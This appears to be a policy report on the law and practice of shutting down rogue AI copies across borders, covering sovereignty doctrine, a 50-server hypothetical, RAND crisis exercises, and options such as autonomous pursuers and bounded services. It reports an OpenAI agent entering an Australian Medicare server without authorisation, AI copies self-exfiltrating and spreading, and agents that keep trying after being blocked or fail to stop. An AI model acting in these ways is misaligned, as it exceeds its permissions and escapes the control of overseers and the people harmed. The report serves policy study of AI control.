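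| Rule | What breaks it | Lawful reply |
|---|---|---|
| No police power abroad | Acting as police in another country without its consent | Protest, prosecution of the officers, countermeasures |
| Sovereignty | Entering or affecting computers in another country, though states disagree about how much interference it takes | Protest, countermeasures |
| Non-intervention | Coercing a state over something it is free to decide | Protest, countermeasures |
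| Use of force | Effects comparable to those of a physical attack | Countermeasures, but in most states' view no armed reply |
| Armed attack | The gravest uses of force, usually with deaths or serious destruction | Self-defence, including military force |

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a wronged state may take to make the other state stop its own unlawful conduct. The United States holds that any unlawful use of force gives the victim a right of self-defence, so it treats the last two rows as the same.

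### Police power abroad

The rule against policing abroad goes back to the 1927 *Lotus* case, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice said that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. The French steamer *Lotus* had collided with a Turkish ship in 1926, and eight people died. Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch when he reached Constantinople. The court upheld Turkey's right to do so, but under the same judgment Turkey could not have sent police to Marseille to arrest him.

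Few governments seem to accept the argument that officers who delete something on a foreign machine never left their own country. The UN cybercrime convention gives its parties no right to perform functions on another state's territory that the other state reserves for its own authorities.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) gives the fullest account of how these rules apply to computers. A NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia brought together the legal experts who wrote it, most of them Western. It records their opinion of the law, and no state has signed it. In their view, foreign police violate a country's sovereignty if they take over a botnet's control servers there without that country's consent, because only that country may enforce the law on its territory. By that standard, several of the past clean-ups would have been unlawful in at least some of the countries they reached.

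### The dispute over sovereignty

Governments disagree about whether entering another country's computers is unlawful in itself. In 2018 Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said that current international law has no specific rule against this beyond the ban on intervention. The US Defense Department's chief lawyer took a similar position in 2020. If they are right, a cross-border shutdown is lawful unless it coerces the haven or amounts to force. It is unclear how this view fits with the *Lotus* judgment, which Britain has not renounced.

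France took nearly the opposite position in 2019. According to its armed forces ministry, a state breaches French sovereignty if it carries out any cyberattack on French systems or produces any effect on French territory by digital means. French gendarmes ran the Retadup clean-up that same year, and under France's standard, Peru could have called it a breach of its sovereignty.

The African Union's position, which its Peace and Security Council adopted in January 2024 for all 55 member states, is stricter still. Under it, any unauthorised access by a state to computers in another country is unlawful, however little harm it does. States also may not take enforcement action on another state's territory in response to cyberattacks coming from there, even if the action does no harm. That describes a cross-border shutdown almost exactly, and the position would apply in Nigeria, which was among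 the countries with the most PlugX infections.

In a 2021 paper for a UN working group, China claimed authority over the networks, data and online activity within its borders and treated sovereignty as binding in cyberspace. Russia also stresses sovereignty, and it stayed out of the Budapest Convention largely because one clause lets police obtain data from another member country with only the data holder's permission. Russia argues that states have not agreed when a cyber operation would count as an armed attack, and it wants a new binding treaty. Neither country has published a clear threshold, so each can decide after a shutdown how serious it was.

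These statements are better evidence of what a government would say if it were the target than of how it treats other countries. Russian and Chinese state hackers routinely break into foreign computers. Russia would sound hypocritical if it complained about a shutdown, but it could still complain, and many governments that do not hack anyone would agree with its legal argument.

In July 2025, a UN working group open to every member state finished with a report that all of them accepted, but it left open whether sovereignty is a separate rule. A permanent forum was due to continue the discussion in 2026. By then more than 30 governments had published their own positions, and most of those that discussed sovereignty agreed with France that it is a separate rule, which Britain denies.

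### Coercion and force

In its 1986 ruling on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice defined forbidden intervention as coercion over matters that a state may decide freely, such as its political and economic system. Deleting an AI system puts no obvious pressure on anyone to change a policy. But in 2022 another British attorney general, Suella Braverman, described coercion more broadly, as depriving a state of its freedom of control over such matters. If a country had passed a law allowing autonomous agents to operate, foreign police who deleted them would be overriding that choice, so even Britain might have to call some shutdowns unlawful.

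The UN Charter forbids the use of force. Most governments judge cyber operations by their scale and effects, so an operation that injures people or destroys equipment would count as a use of force, and one that deletes files usually would not. France says an operation without physical damage could also qualify, depending on the circumstances. Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant around 2009, is the usual example of a cyber operation that did qualify. All the Tallinn Manual experts considered it a use of force, but they disagreed about whether it was grave enough to be an armed attack. Iran did not publicly claim to have suffered an armed attack.

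### Lawful reasons to enter anyway

An operation that breaks one of these rules can still be lawful if the state carrying it out has a recognised justification. Most of these justifications developed through disputes between governments, and they are poorly suited to harm caused by software that no state directs.

An operation that the haven has agreed to is no longer a cross-border shutdown and needs no justification. The consent has to come from the state, because a cloud company that hands over a password, or a person whose hijacked TV box is running a copy, cannot waive the rights of the country where the machine is. A government could agree in private to avoid appearing weak, but it could then deny having agreed if the operation went wrong. Where a militia controls the territory, the recognised government can still consent, but other countries disagree about who that government is in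 Myanmar.

The haven may also have broken its own duty not to knowingly let its territory be used for acts against the rights of other states. The International Court of Justice stated this duty in a case about two British destroyers that struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel in October 1946, where 44 sailors died. The court never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships.

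This reasoning suits rogue AI copies well, because it applies regardless of who made the dangerous thing or whether anybody still controls it. The duty does depend on what the government knows. Sending a government a list of addresses with good evidence therefore matters legally even if it ignores the list, because it can then hardly claim it did not know. The duty is to take feasible measures, so a country that tries to remove the copies and fails has not broken it. France and the African Union accept that the duty applies to cyber operations, but Britain said in 2021 that state practice had not yet established it as a binding rule in cyberspace.

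The British navy's response to the mines is an even closer parallel to a cross-border shutdown. Three weeks after the explosions, it swept the channel without Albania's permission, arguing that it had to secure the evidence. The court ruled that this violated Albanian sovereignty, but it treated Albania's failure to carry out its duties as an extenuating circumstance and imposed no penalty on Britain beyond declaring the violation. A court today might well treat a careful shutdown the same way, as a breach with little consequence.

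A state can justify countermeasures only if the state they target has committed a wrongful act. Attacks by AI copies that nobody directs are not the haven state's conduct, so they do not meet this condition. The haven's only possible wrongful act is its failure to act against the copies, and that counts only if it had a binding duty to act. If it did, another government could take countermeasures if the haven was capable and refused, but not if it was willing and lacked the means.

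Under articles that a UN legal commission drafted in 2001, which courts widely follow, countermeasures must also be proportionate, temporary and as reversible as possible, and must aim to make the other state comply. Deleting the weights would be hard to reconcile with these limits. Officers could instead encrypt the files and offer the haven the key once it had dealt with the copies itself. The acting state must normally give notice first, which could give the copies time to move, though the articles make an exception for urgent cases. If its legal claim turns out to be wrong, it has broken international law.

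The necessity defence does not require wrongdoing by the haven state, so it is the best fit for software that no state directs. Britain's bombing of the *Torrey Canyon* in 1967 is a standard example. The Liberian-registered tanker had run aground off Cornwall and was leaking oil, and nobody protested when the Royal Air Force set the oil on fire. But the wreck was in international waters, so there was no territorial state to object. Japan's active cyber defence law would apply the same justification inside other countries.

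A state can validly plead necessity only if a grave and imminent peril threatens one of its essential interests and the shutdown is the only way to prevent it. The shutdown must also not seriously damage another state's essential interests, and the state pleading necessity must not have contributed to the danger. A fraud campaign would probably not be grave enough. If companies outside the haven were removing copies faster than they could multiply, a shutdown would probably not be the only way to prevent the peril. A government that had encouraged the release of the model, or failed to supervise the company that lost control of it, might fail the last condition. Even if the plea is valid, the state may still have to pay for the damage.

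Self-defence is a response to an armed attack, so a state could invoke it only if the copies had caused deaths or destruction on a large scale. The United States and some allies believe that a state may then use force against a non-state group in a country that is "unwilling or unable" to stop it. The United States made this argument to the UN in 2014 for its strikes on Islamic State in Syria. Critics, including Mexico and Brazil, say the doctrine lets powerful states decide for themselves when a weaker one has failed to stop a group. France does not accept self-defence against groups that no state directs, except those that resemble a state, such as Islamic State. A scattered set of programs resembles a state much less. Governments that accept the doctrine have applied it to organised groups of people, and nobody knows whether they would extend it to software.

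### Fifty servers

Suppose rogue AI copies are running on 50 rented servers in a commercial data centre in a haven country. They have been breaking into the networks of companies in a second country, which has sent the servers' addresses and the evidence to the haven's government. The haven refuses to act. One night, police in the second country enter the servers remotely, stop the programs and delete the weights. They touch nothing else, and the data centre's owner has the machines working again by the next evening.

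If police delete AI copies from servers in a haven country without its consent, the shutdown is unlawful under the *Lotus* rule unless something excuses it. It would also breach sovereignty by the published standards of France and the African Union, while Britain would say that no separate sovereignty rule exists for cyber operations. The Tallinn Manual reports that its experts disagreed over whether deleting data is enough interference to breach sovereignty, but its rules would still make this shutdown a breach because the police would be taking over a function of the haven's government. The shutdown would not be a use of force on any mainstream view if the machines still work and nobody is hurt.

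The second country's best legal defence is that the shutdown was a countermeasure against the haven's refusal. To use that defence, the police should have encrypted the weights instead of deleting them. A plea of necessity would probably fail if the copies had only stolen money. The haven could lawfully protest, demand an apology and charge the officers with hacking, as the FSB did with an FBI agent in 2002, but it could not lawfully reply with military force.

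Now suppose the police's list was two days old, and one of the 50 addresses had since passed to a hospital that kept its laboratory results on the server. The deletion erases the results, surgeons postpone operations for three days, and a patient dies while an ambulance is taking her to another hospital.

The second country can now rely much less on Britain's position. Braverman's 2022 examples of unlawful intervention included disabling hospital computer systems. The second country could reply that it never meant to coerce anyone, and most of the Tallinn experts thought that intervention requires intent. That reply would help less against a claim that it had used force. Most of the experts judged armed attacks by scale and effects, regardless of intent. One death at one hospital is far from what governments usually call an armed attack, but the haven could argue that the shutdown was a use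 of force.

The argument would depend on whether the deletion caused the death, which can be hard to prove. In September 2020 criminals encrypted 30 servers at Düsseldorf's university hospital, apparently by mistake, since their ransom note was addressed to the university. When police told them they had hit a hospital, they handed over the decryption key. Meanwhile, an ambulance had taken a woman to a hospital in another city instead, where she died. German prosecutors considered a homicide case but could not show that the delay had killed her.

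The mistake also weakens the second country's justifications. The police cannot restore the laboratory results, so the operation is no longer reversible. A plea of necessity is weaker if the act seriously harmed an essential interest of the haven, and a working hospital would probably count as one. The second country would almost certainly owe compensation. It could have avoided the problem by checking who was using each address on the night of the operation, although that would be difficult if the rogue copy shared a machine with other customers.

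### Who does the haven think did it?

Before consulting the *Tallinn Manual*, a government whose hospital has just lost its records will want to know who caused the loss and whether more is coming.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND crisis exercise run in four two-hour sessions over two months from spring 2025. Players acting as senior US national security officials learned that a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that similar attacks had occurred around the world. They had to advise the president without knowing who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were still spreading.

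The facts of the attack were the same in each case, but the response players wanted depended on who they thought was responsible. Those who suspected China called it an act of war and wanted a forceful response to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. They saw these responses as incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help.

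Players in all four sessions also worried about follow-up attacks, and said that not knowing whether more were coming would push them towards more aggressive responses. A haven's ministers would face the same uncertainty if 50 servers in one of their data centres stopped working, because they couldn't tell whether the operation was over or had just begun. Whoever carried out the shutdown could remove some of that pressure by promptly telling them what was done, why, and that it has finished, but this would mean admitting responsibility.

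Once they knew the attacker was a rogue AI, the players wanted ways to counterattack. Their suggestions ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. They also asked for rules of engagement drawn up in advance and a private channel to China. The two governments have since announced such a channel.

The exercise is modest evidence. Of the 50 places across the four sessions, 17 went to current or former officials and the rest to analysts, and role-players risk nothing by recommending war. The scenario was also far more violent than the loss of 50 servers. But in every session the advice depended on who the suspect was, and this probably applies at least as strongly to governments that trust each other less.

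Working out who is responsible may also become harder. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, point out that investigators have traditionally identified attackers by their behaviour, assuming that a person is operating the tools. Agents working without a human operator can leave false signals, and thousands of them may act for one person. A haven that had refused to believe the rogue copies existed might see the blank servers and suspect a foreign intelligence agency of staging the whole incident.

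### Could it lead to war?

Rival states have been breaking into each other's networks for decades, and this has rarely led to anything worse. Russia's NotPetya malware spread far beyond its Ukrainian targets in 2017 and caused billions of dollars in damage, but no government treated it as grounds for war. Fighting would do far more harm than most cyber operations do, and governments usually have time to talk before it starts.

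The most important factor is how much time governments have to talk. If a shutdown disrupts banks or hospitals, leaders have days to establish what happened. Damage to ports or power stations is more serious, but a government prepared to cause it on purpose has usually already accepted the risk of war. The worst case is an operation that reaches military systems connected to nuclear weapons. A Russian missile would take about 25 minutes to reach the United States, and a government that finds an intruder near its warning or command systems during a crisis may fear that somebody is trying to disarm it before a strike.

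Old equipment gives some protection against this. Senior American officers have judged the cyber threat to their nuclear command systems fairly small because those systems have few outside connections. But modernisation is adding connections, and conventional and nuclear forces increasingly share satellites, networks and commercial software. Flaws have also turned up before, such as a weak firewall in the 1990s that could have let outsiders send launch orders to American submarines in the Atlantic.

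A state is unlikely to treat the shutdown of fifty rented servers in a commercial data centre as an attack, unless the data centre also serves its army. The country carrying out the shutdown might not know whether it does. The United States and China have the intelligence services to find out which systems to avoid. A smaller state, or a company working from a list of addresses, is more likely to enter a sensitive system by mistake. A rogue copy might also enter one, and the government that detected the intrusion could blame a rival state.

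Leaders would also need a way to explain themselves quickly. Washington and Moscow set up a direct line after the Cuban missile crisis and extended it to cyber incidents in 2013, but in 2024 the Kremlin said it was not in use. Leaders would therefore have the weakest channel for explaining a shutdown in Russia, where a misunderstanding would be most dangerous.

### Australia and the Medicare portal

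In 2026 Australia's government had to decide how to respond to an unauthorised entry by a foreign AI agent. On 18 June, or early on 19 June in Australia, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending as part of an internal test. It tried and failed to get unpublished data from a government health institute, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It then turned to a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and found that it could run commands on the server through the public reporting page without a password. It read program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

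Australia did not notice the breach. OpenAI recorded the incident internally by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed a public mailbox for security tips, where nobody read the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it in New York later that month. He called it "obviously unacceptable" and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). His deputy, Richard Marles, called the entry unauthorised but its impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

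Ministers treated the matter as one for domestic law. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents* reported that a task force would consider whether the agent's entry had broken Australian criminal law and whether that law was adequate. OpenAI apologised and promised its own Australian task force, The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported on 29 September. In November the government accepted every recommendation of its review, including compulsory reporting of such incidents and a new regulator with powers to penalise companies, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Head Topics, a news aggregator, reported in *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* that the police had not opened an investigation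 because nobody had formally reported a crime, and that OpenAI was unlikely to face consequences.

Australia's calm response does not show that governments generally tolerate such intrusions. Australia is a treaty ally of the United States and shares intelligence with it, so it had good reason to accept that the entry was an accident. It might have reacted very differently to the same test file from a Chinese company's agent. International law on sovereignty binds states, but the intruder was a company's agent, and nobody suggested that Washington had directed it. OpenAI also admitted what had happened and apologised, and its agent had deleted nothing. In the 50-server case, a foreign government would have deliberately destroyed files after the haven had refused.

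The incident does show that a government can miss an entry into its own systems for almost three months. A haven is therefore more likely to learn of a clean shutdown from the data centre's owner, or from the state that carried it out, than from its own monitoring.

Cases between rivals are more relevant, though they concern alleged spying and sabotage rather than shutdowns. In April 2025, police in the Chinese city of Harbin accused three people they described as American intelligence agents of cyberattacks during the Asian Winter Games, and put them on a wanted list. That October, China's security ministry accused the US National Security Agency of breaking into the centre that keeps China's official time. Beijing responded with publicity and criminal charges, which is roughly what the law would allow a haven to do after a clean shutdown. Neither case involved a death or a hospital, or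 happened during a military crisis.

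## Would pursuit across borders have to be autonomous?

In the failed version of the 50-server example, police relied on a two-day-old list of addresses. If the copies had been multiplying, the list would also have missed the newest ones. One proposed answer is an autonomous pursuer, an AI system that finds and disables rogue copies without human approval of each action.

### The argument from speed

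Palisade's copies took 30 to 60 minutes to set up. If every copy made another each hour and there were enough vulnerable machines, one copy would become more than a thousand in ten hours. Going by the 2013–14 assessment, a government that immediately asked for mutual legal assistance could expect to wait six to 24 months for an answer.

The targets would also differ from one another. The model that Air and colleagues tested used a different flaw at each step of the chain that crossed four countries. In a typical run by Guan and colleagues, the worm spread from one machine to 27 over five generations, and when a machine resisted one copy, other copies tried other methods until one got in. Police could send the same delete command to every computer infected with PlugX, but to disable copies like these they might need a new way into each machine, and few people have the skill to find one.

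Delay does the most harm at the beginning. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short period after an AI has escaped but before it has built up spare copies. A single shutdown might end the incident during that window. He adds that some incidents could move faster than people can make decisions.

This argument depends on how quickly copies reproduce outside a laboratory. Copies outside a haven die out if each one lasts, on average, for less time than it needs to make a successor. If making a successor takes two days, defenders have that long to find, confirm and disable each copy, and an officer's one-hour approval uses about 2% of the time. If it takes an hour, the approval uses all of it. Hourly copying is probably close to the upper limit, because Palisade's agents did not have to search for targets, and vulnerable machines with large GPUs are scarce. But nobody has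 measured the real rate, and it could rise as models improve.

### Where the time goes

Removing a copy takes five steps, and human approval is only part of one of them.

| Step | What software can speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the copy | Sorting alarms, running decoys | Getting companies to share what they see |
| Confirming what it is | Collecting evidence about the machine | Questioning whoever rents or owns it |
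| Deciding to act | Preparing the case for an officer or judge | Getting consent from the other country |
| Disabling it | Working out a way into the machine | Little, once somebody has approved it |
| Checking the result | Watching for copies that return | Learning whether anything else broke |

Detection took longest in the incidents of 2026. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents a week after it ended, and Australia learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI told it. A pursuer allowed to act instantly would not have helped until somebody knew there was something to pursue. Software can help with the search. *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents* (Kraprayoon, Staes-Polet and colleagues) proposes AI systems that filter and rank the growing number of alarms, and a standard format for AI companies to report threats from agents. Neither proposal requires software to decide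 what to shut down.

Confirming that nobody controls a program is harder to automate. For a copy on a rented GPU, investigators need payment records or an answer from the account holder. An AI system could request the records within seconds, but it couldn't force a host in a haven country to hand them over. If the copy is on a hijacked machine, a phone call to the owner can usually settle the question.

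Pursuit across a border involves two decisions, one at home and one in the other country. An officer or judge at home can approve an operation within hours, and one approval can cover many machines, as the American PlugX warrants did. The other country's consent may take months or never come. An autonomous pursuer saves the hours spent on approval at home. It avoids the wait for foreign consent only if it enters without that consent, which human officers could also do.

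Software would help most with disabling the copies. In a 2016 contest held by DARPA, the US defence research agency, programs attacked and defended software with no human help. The winner, Mayhem, found flaws, chose which of its own to repair and decided which opponents to attack. In a DARPA contest in 2025, automated systems took an average of 45 minutes per task to find and fix flaws. But a program could work out how to enter 500 machines and then wait for one human order before entering any of them. This might work better than disabling copies as they were found, because the first disappearances could warn the rest.

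Approval becomes a bottleneck if there are enough copies. In the earlier model, with 1,000 copies in a haven and fast removal elsewhere, the authorities removed 150 copies a day. If an officer needed ten minutes to review each case, that would take 25 hours of work, or four people on ordinary shifts. With slower removal, they removed 600 a day, which would need 13 people. At 10,000 a day, it would need more than 200, and their managers would be under pressure to cut the ten minutes to one.

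### RAND's options for a catastrophe

Sending officers to a list of addresses would clearly not be enough to stop a rogue AI that had already spread around the world. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) looked for measures that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with global effect. The paper assumes an AI that threatens human well-being on a broad scale and the survival of the US government, and it leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre.

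Nuclear weapons detonated high above the ground would send out an electromagnetic pulse, which induces high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics. At its strongest, the pulse would put about 500 volts on a one-centimetre antenna. But a windowless building with metal siding would cut the field inside to about a tenth, and large data centres may have similar shielding. Each weapon would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover.

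Nobody can find out how much damage the pulse would do without setting it off. It would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate. It could also cripple the power grids that people would need to fight back, while an AI with backups or shielded robots carried on. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be viable, and that authorities who know where their targets are would do better to cut the electricity there.

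A global internet shutdown could start with the largest networks, which carry traffic between all the others. If they all stopped announcing their routes, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But the United States would have to control almost all of these networks at once, and Vermeer thinks most are probably based abroad.

The domain name system looks easier to attack. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system, and nine of those organisations are based in the United States. If the root servers were shut down, most lookups would fail after about a day, once the records stored elsewhere had expired. But a capable AI could use IP addresses instead.

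The remaining method is to disconnect cables and the exchanges where networks meet. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of undersea cables could disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would still work. Vermeer considers it impossible to complete a physical disconnection quickly enough to be useful. All three methods might slow or contain the AI, but none would remove it, and people would have to organise the clean-up without the internet.

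**Tool AI** means narrow AI systems with little or no freedom to choose their own goals. "Digital vermin", one of two kinds Vermeer considers, would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up computing power so that the rogue AI had less. They would have to break into computers and adapt to new ones. Ideally they would also contain a kill switch, but Vermeer treats it as optional because the rogue AI might find and use it. He is unsure whether the vermin could compete with a powerful opponent.

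The second kind, "hunter/killer AI", would track the rogue AI from system to system and remove it. It would need to adapt as fast as the rogue AI while staying under human control, and Vermeer suspects that these requirements may be incompatible. Its main advantage would be that it could run openly in large data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power. Gruetzemacher, who reviewed the paper before publication, also thinks such a system would probably have to be as unconstrained as its target. He would use it mainly to clean up after an AI had been contained, because it couldn't quickly cut off the power and networks that the AI relied on.

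Vermeer considers tool AI more likely to work than the other two options, but calls it highly speculative. He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide, that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that prevention matters most.

Much smaller models, such as those in Palisade's experiment, might be easier to hunt. A government could run a far stronger model against them and might not have to give that model much autonomy.

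### Welchia

Digital vermin have a precedent in Welchia, a worm that an unknown author released in August 2003. Another worm, Blaster, had infected large numbers of Windows computers that month. Welchia entered through the flaw Blaster had used, deleted Blaster, downloaded and installed Microsoft's patch, and restarted the computer. It then looked for other machines to repair, and it was programmed to delete itself in 2004.

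The worm generated so much traffic searching for new machines that it overloaded networks. It took up much of the capacity of the US Navy and Marine Corps intranet, disrupted check-in at Air Canada and shut down the State Department's system for checking visa applicants for several hours. Many of the affected organisations would have welcomed the patch, but they couldn't test it first or choose when it arrived. The author couldn't call the worm back, so the only limit was its expiry date.

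Welchia went wrong because it spread by itself, which automatic malware removal does not require. The French police server that cleaned up Retadup replied to more than 850,000 computers without anyone approving each reply. But it answered only machines that contacted it, sent them all the same command and could be switched off. Those limits gave protection that Welchia's harmless purpose did not, because Welchia did its damage through the way it searched for other computers.

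### Bounded services

Retadup's replacement server resembles what the engineer Eric Drexler recommended for AI in general. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that advanced AI need not be an agent that pursues its own goals over long periods. Developers could instead build many separate services, each doing a defined task with limited time and resources. People could compare the plans these services produced and choose between them. Drexler thought this oversight need not slow the work much, since people can judge aims and results without following every step.

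A bounded service is an AI system that does one defined task within fixed limits and then stops. In a takedown, one service could sort alarms and another could collect evidence about a particular machine. A third could find a way into the machine, test it on a replica and list every file it would change. If an officer read and approved the list, a fourth service would make those changes, report what happened and shut down. None of them would have the open-ended goal of eliminating rogue copies.

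Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026), who studied the defence of power grids, likewise recommend "bounded autonomy rooted in human judgment" and explicit thresholds for human involvement. Under one such threshold for takedowns, software might act alone on a server used only by one identified rogue copy, but refer any machine shared with other customers to an officer.

The threshold could also depend on whether the action is reversible. Gruetzemacher distinguishes circuit breakers, which act automatically and reset quickly, from escalatory measures, which need authorisation at increasingly high levels. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down automatically when readings go outside safe limits. He thinks governments could set up similar breakers for AI now with fairly little political difficulty, including advance agreements to disconnect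 infrastructure across borders. If a breaker fails, the connection should stay cut.

But he recommends breakers mainly for accidents, such as many AI systems reacting to one another too quickly. Against an AI that actively resists control, he prefers deliberate steps that people authorise and keep in place until they have verified the result. Copies that dodge takedowns are resisting control, so his framework would leave the main decisions to people. Software could still disconnect a suspicious machine for an hour while a person decides whether to delete anything. Wrongly disconnecting a hospital for an hour is serious, but unlike deletion it would leave the hospital's records intact.

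### Consent before the emergency

Governments can also shorten the legal delay by agreeing beforehand on what each may do, as they have in other fields. Under a 2004 agreement, American officers who suspect a Liberian-flagged ship in international waters of carrying materials for weapons of mass destruction may ask Liberia for permission to board it. If Liberia does not answer within two hours, they may board. Within Europe's Schengen area, police chasing certain suspects may cross a land border without asking first, but must contact the local authorities and stop if told to.

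A similar agreement for rogue copies could name the kinds of machine that foreign teams may enter, the evidence they must send and a deadline for objections. If a country did not object in time, the clean-up would go ahead, whereas Sekoia did not clean up PlugX in countries that did not reply. The new rule would suit the many countries that have no objection but nobody available to reply. If copies needed two days to reproduce, as in the example, a two-hour deadline would leave most of that time for the clean-up.

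Standing teams would make such powers usable at night and at weekends. Europol has hosted a Joint Cybercrime Action Taskforce since 2014, with officers from different countries working in the same building in The Hague. A takedown team could work the same way, with an officer from each member country authorised to approve action on machines in that country. Those officers would have to know whom to call in their own country about a data centre that also serves a ministry or an army.

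### Refusal and rubber stamps

A state that refuses to remove the copies will not sign an agreement to consent in advance, or may withdraw when the first request arrives. Russia stayed out of the Budapest Convention over a much narrower power to obtain data. Advance consent covers slow or poorly equipped governments but not hostile ones. It could still be valuable if delay is a more common problem than refusal, as seems likely for rogue AI. Copies could gather in the few countries that did not sign, but they would be easier to cut off from outside there.

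Human approval can also become a formality. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the plane as an incoming missile, and the soldiers who approved the shot had about a minute to decide and little information except what the computer had supplied. An officer who had to approve thousands of takedowns a day would be in much the same position. The software would have written the evidence, and the officer would have little time to find a reason to refuse.

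When the copies are alike, approving one method for a group of nearly identical machines, as the PlugX warrants did, avoids this. If the copies differ, officers could examine a random sample closely and halt the whole batch when they find an error. This gives up individual approval but keeps a review that can still result in rejection.

Services can also turn back into an agent. If each program automatically passes its findings to the next, and the last one disables the machine, the whole chain is an autonomous pursuer, however narrow its parts are. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems which choose their own actions will tend to outcompete those that only advise people. A takedown team would face that pressure whenever a copy escaped while someone was reading a report. Separating the services by law or contract might slow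 the change, but the team would still see the officer's step as the obvious one to remove.

### Would a haven react worse to an autonomous pursuer?

Ministers in a haven may not know or care whether a person approved deleting their hospital's records. They care about the effects of autonomy, and some of these could be good. A program can check who is using an address a second before it acts, which would have caught the mistake in the 50-server example. It can also change only what it needs to and record every command.

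An autonomous system, though, can repeat an error very quickly. If 1% of its identifications are wrong, a system that disables 10,000 machines will wrongly disable about 100 of them, possibly within hours. A human team that disables 50 servers at the same error rate would probably make no mistakes, and if it did make one, it would have time to hear the complaint before continuing.

The law does not excuse such errors. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* treats autonomous software as a tool of the state that activates it, so unintended effects can still breach sovereignty or amount to a use of force. The paper uses the example of Stuxnet, which spread by accident to computers in other countries but did no damage there because it had been programmed for the exact equipment at the Iranian plant. An AI version that worked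 out its own methods might be less predictable, and the state that released it would be responsible for whatever it did in those countries.

The main worry in an Australian Army Research Centre paper is software that automatically strikes back at attackers abroad. It would have to establish which state was responsible, how serious the attack was and whether peaceful measures were still available. Some of those judgments are political, and the paper argues that programmers can't write them into code. A pursuer that only deleted rogue copies would not need to judge whether an armed attack had taken place, but it would still have to judge whether a haven had truly refused to act and whether deleting the copies was necessary and proportionate.

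The haven might also mistake the pursuer for a rogue AI, since both would break in, install software, and perhaps start further copies and resist deletion. In a crisis exercise run by Smith and colleagues, advice depended on who the players thought was responsible. A haven's technicians might conclude that a second rogue AI had arrived, or that a rival state was invading. The pursuing state could reduce the confusion by giving its software a verifiable signature, similar to the credentials that Kraprayoon and colleagues propose for legitimate agents that deal with critical infrastructure. But a signature would also help the rogue copies recognise the pursuer, and it would help the haven only if the pursuing state was willing to admit responsibility.

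An autonomous pursuer differs most from a human team in how reliably it can be recalled. Officers can stop when their government tells them to, for example because the haven has started removing the copies itself, at which point the law requires countermeasures to end. A pursuer running on the acting state's own computers could be switched off there. If it had spread to machines in the haven, a stop order would have to reach every copy of it, and the haven or the rogue copies might block the order. A pursuer that its makers could no longer switch off would itself fit the definition of a rogue AI copy. Requiring each copy of the pursuer to stop when it loses contact with its operators would reduce this risk, but the rogue copies could then stop the pursuer by cutting the connection.

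### Do such agents stop when they should?

The agents best qualified to hunt rogue copies are those trained to break into computers, and their recent record is discouraging. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) lists nine incidents from 2025 and 2026. Agents failed to stop safely in six, stopped partly in one and stopped safely in one. Whether they stopped safely in the Australian portal incident is unknown. Seven of the nine took place during evaluations and the other two during internal tests, one of which had effects only in an isolated environment. The list includes only cases where something had already gone wrong, so it cannot show how often agents misbehave. The paper also cites a study in which a strict policy blocked an action in 33% of 2,051 trials, and blocked agents tended to keep trying until time ran out or they gave a wrong answer.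 A pursuing agent that kept trying after being blocked would be dangerous on a foreign network.

The American programme for private cyber operations does not rule out using such agents. Just Security proposes eight guardrails. Besides tests on simulated networks, a narrower set of targets and a way for operators to intervene or shut the system down, it asks for:

- certification by senior officials that the system is fit for use, and by political leaders that using it is appropriate, with the reasons sent to committees of Congress;
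- monitoring in real time during tests and operations;
- prompt, detailed logs that nobody can alter;
- heavier penalties for companies that break their contracts or act negligently or recklessly;
- stricter reporting to Congress when an operation exceeds its limits, with as much made public as possible.

The tests and the power to intervene deal directly with agents that don't stop. The certification and reporting rules would make somebody answerable inside the United States. But none of the eight requires anyone to warn or inform the country where the machines are, so they would do little to calm a government that had just discovered an intruder. Notifying that government as soon as the operation ended would take little extra effort. The shutdown control is also only as reliable as the connection to the agent, which is another reason for running the agent from the operator's own computers.

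### Consent and autonomy

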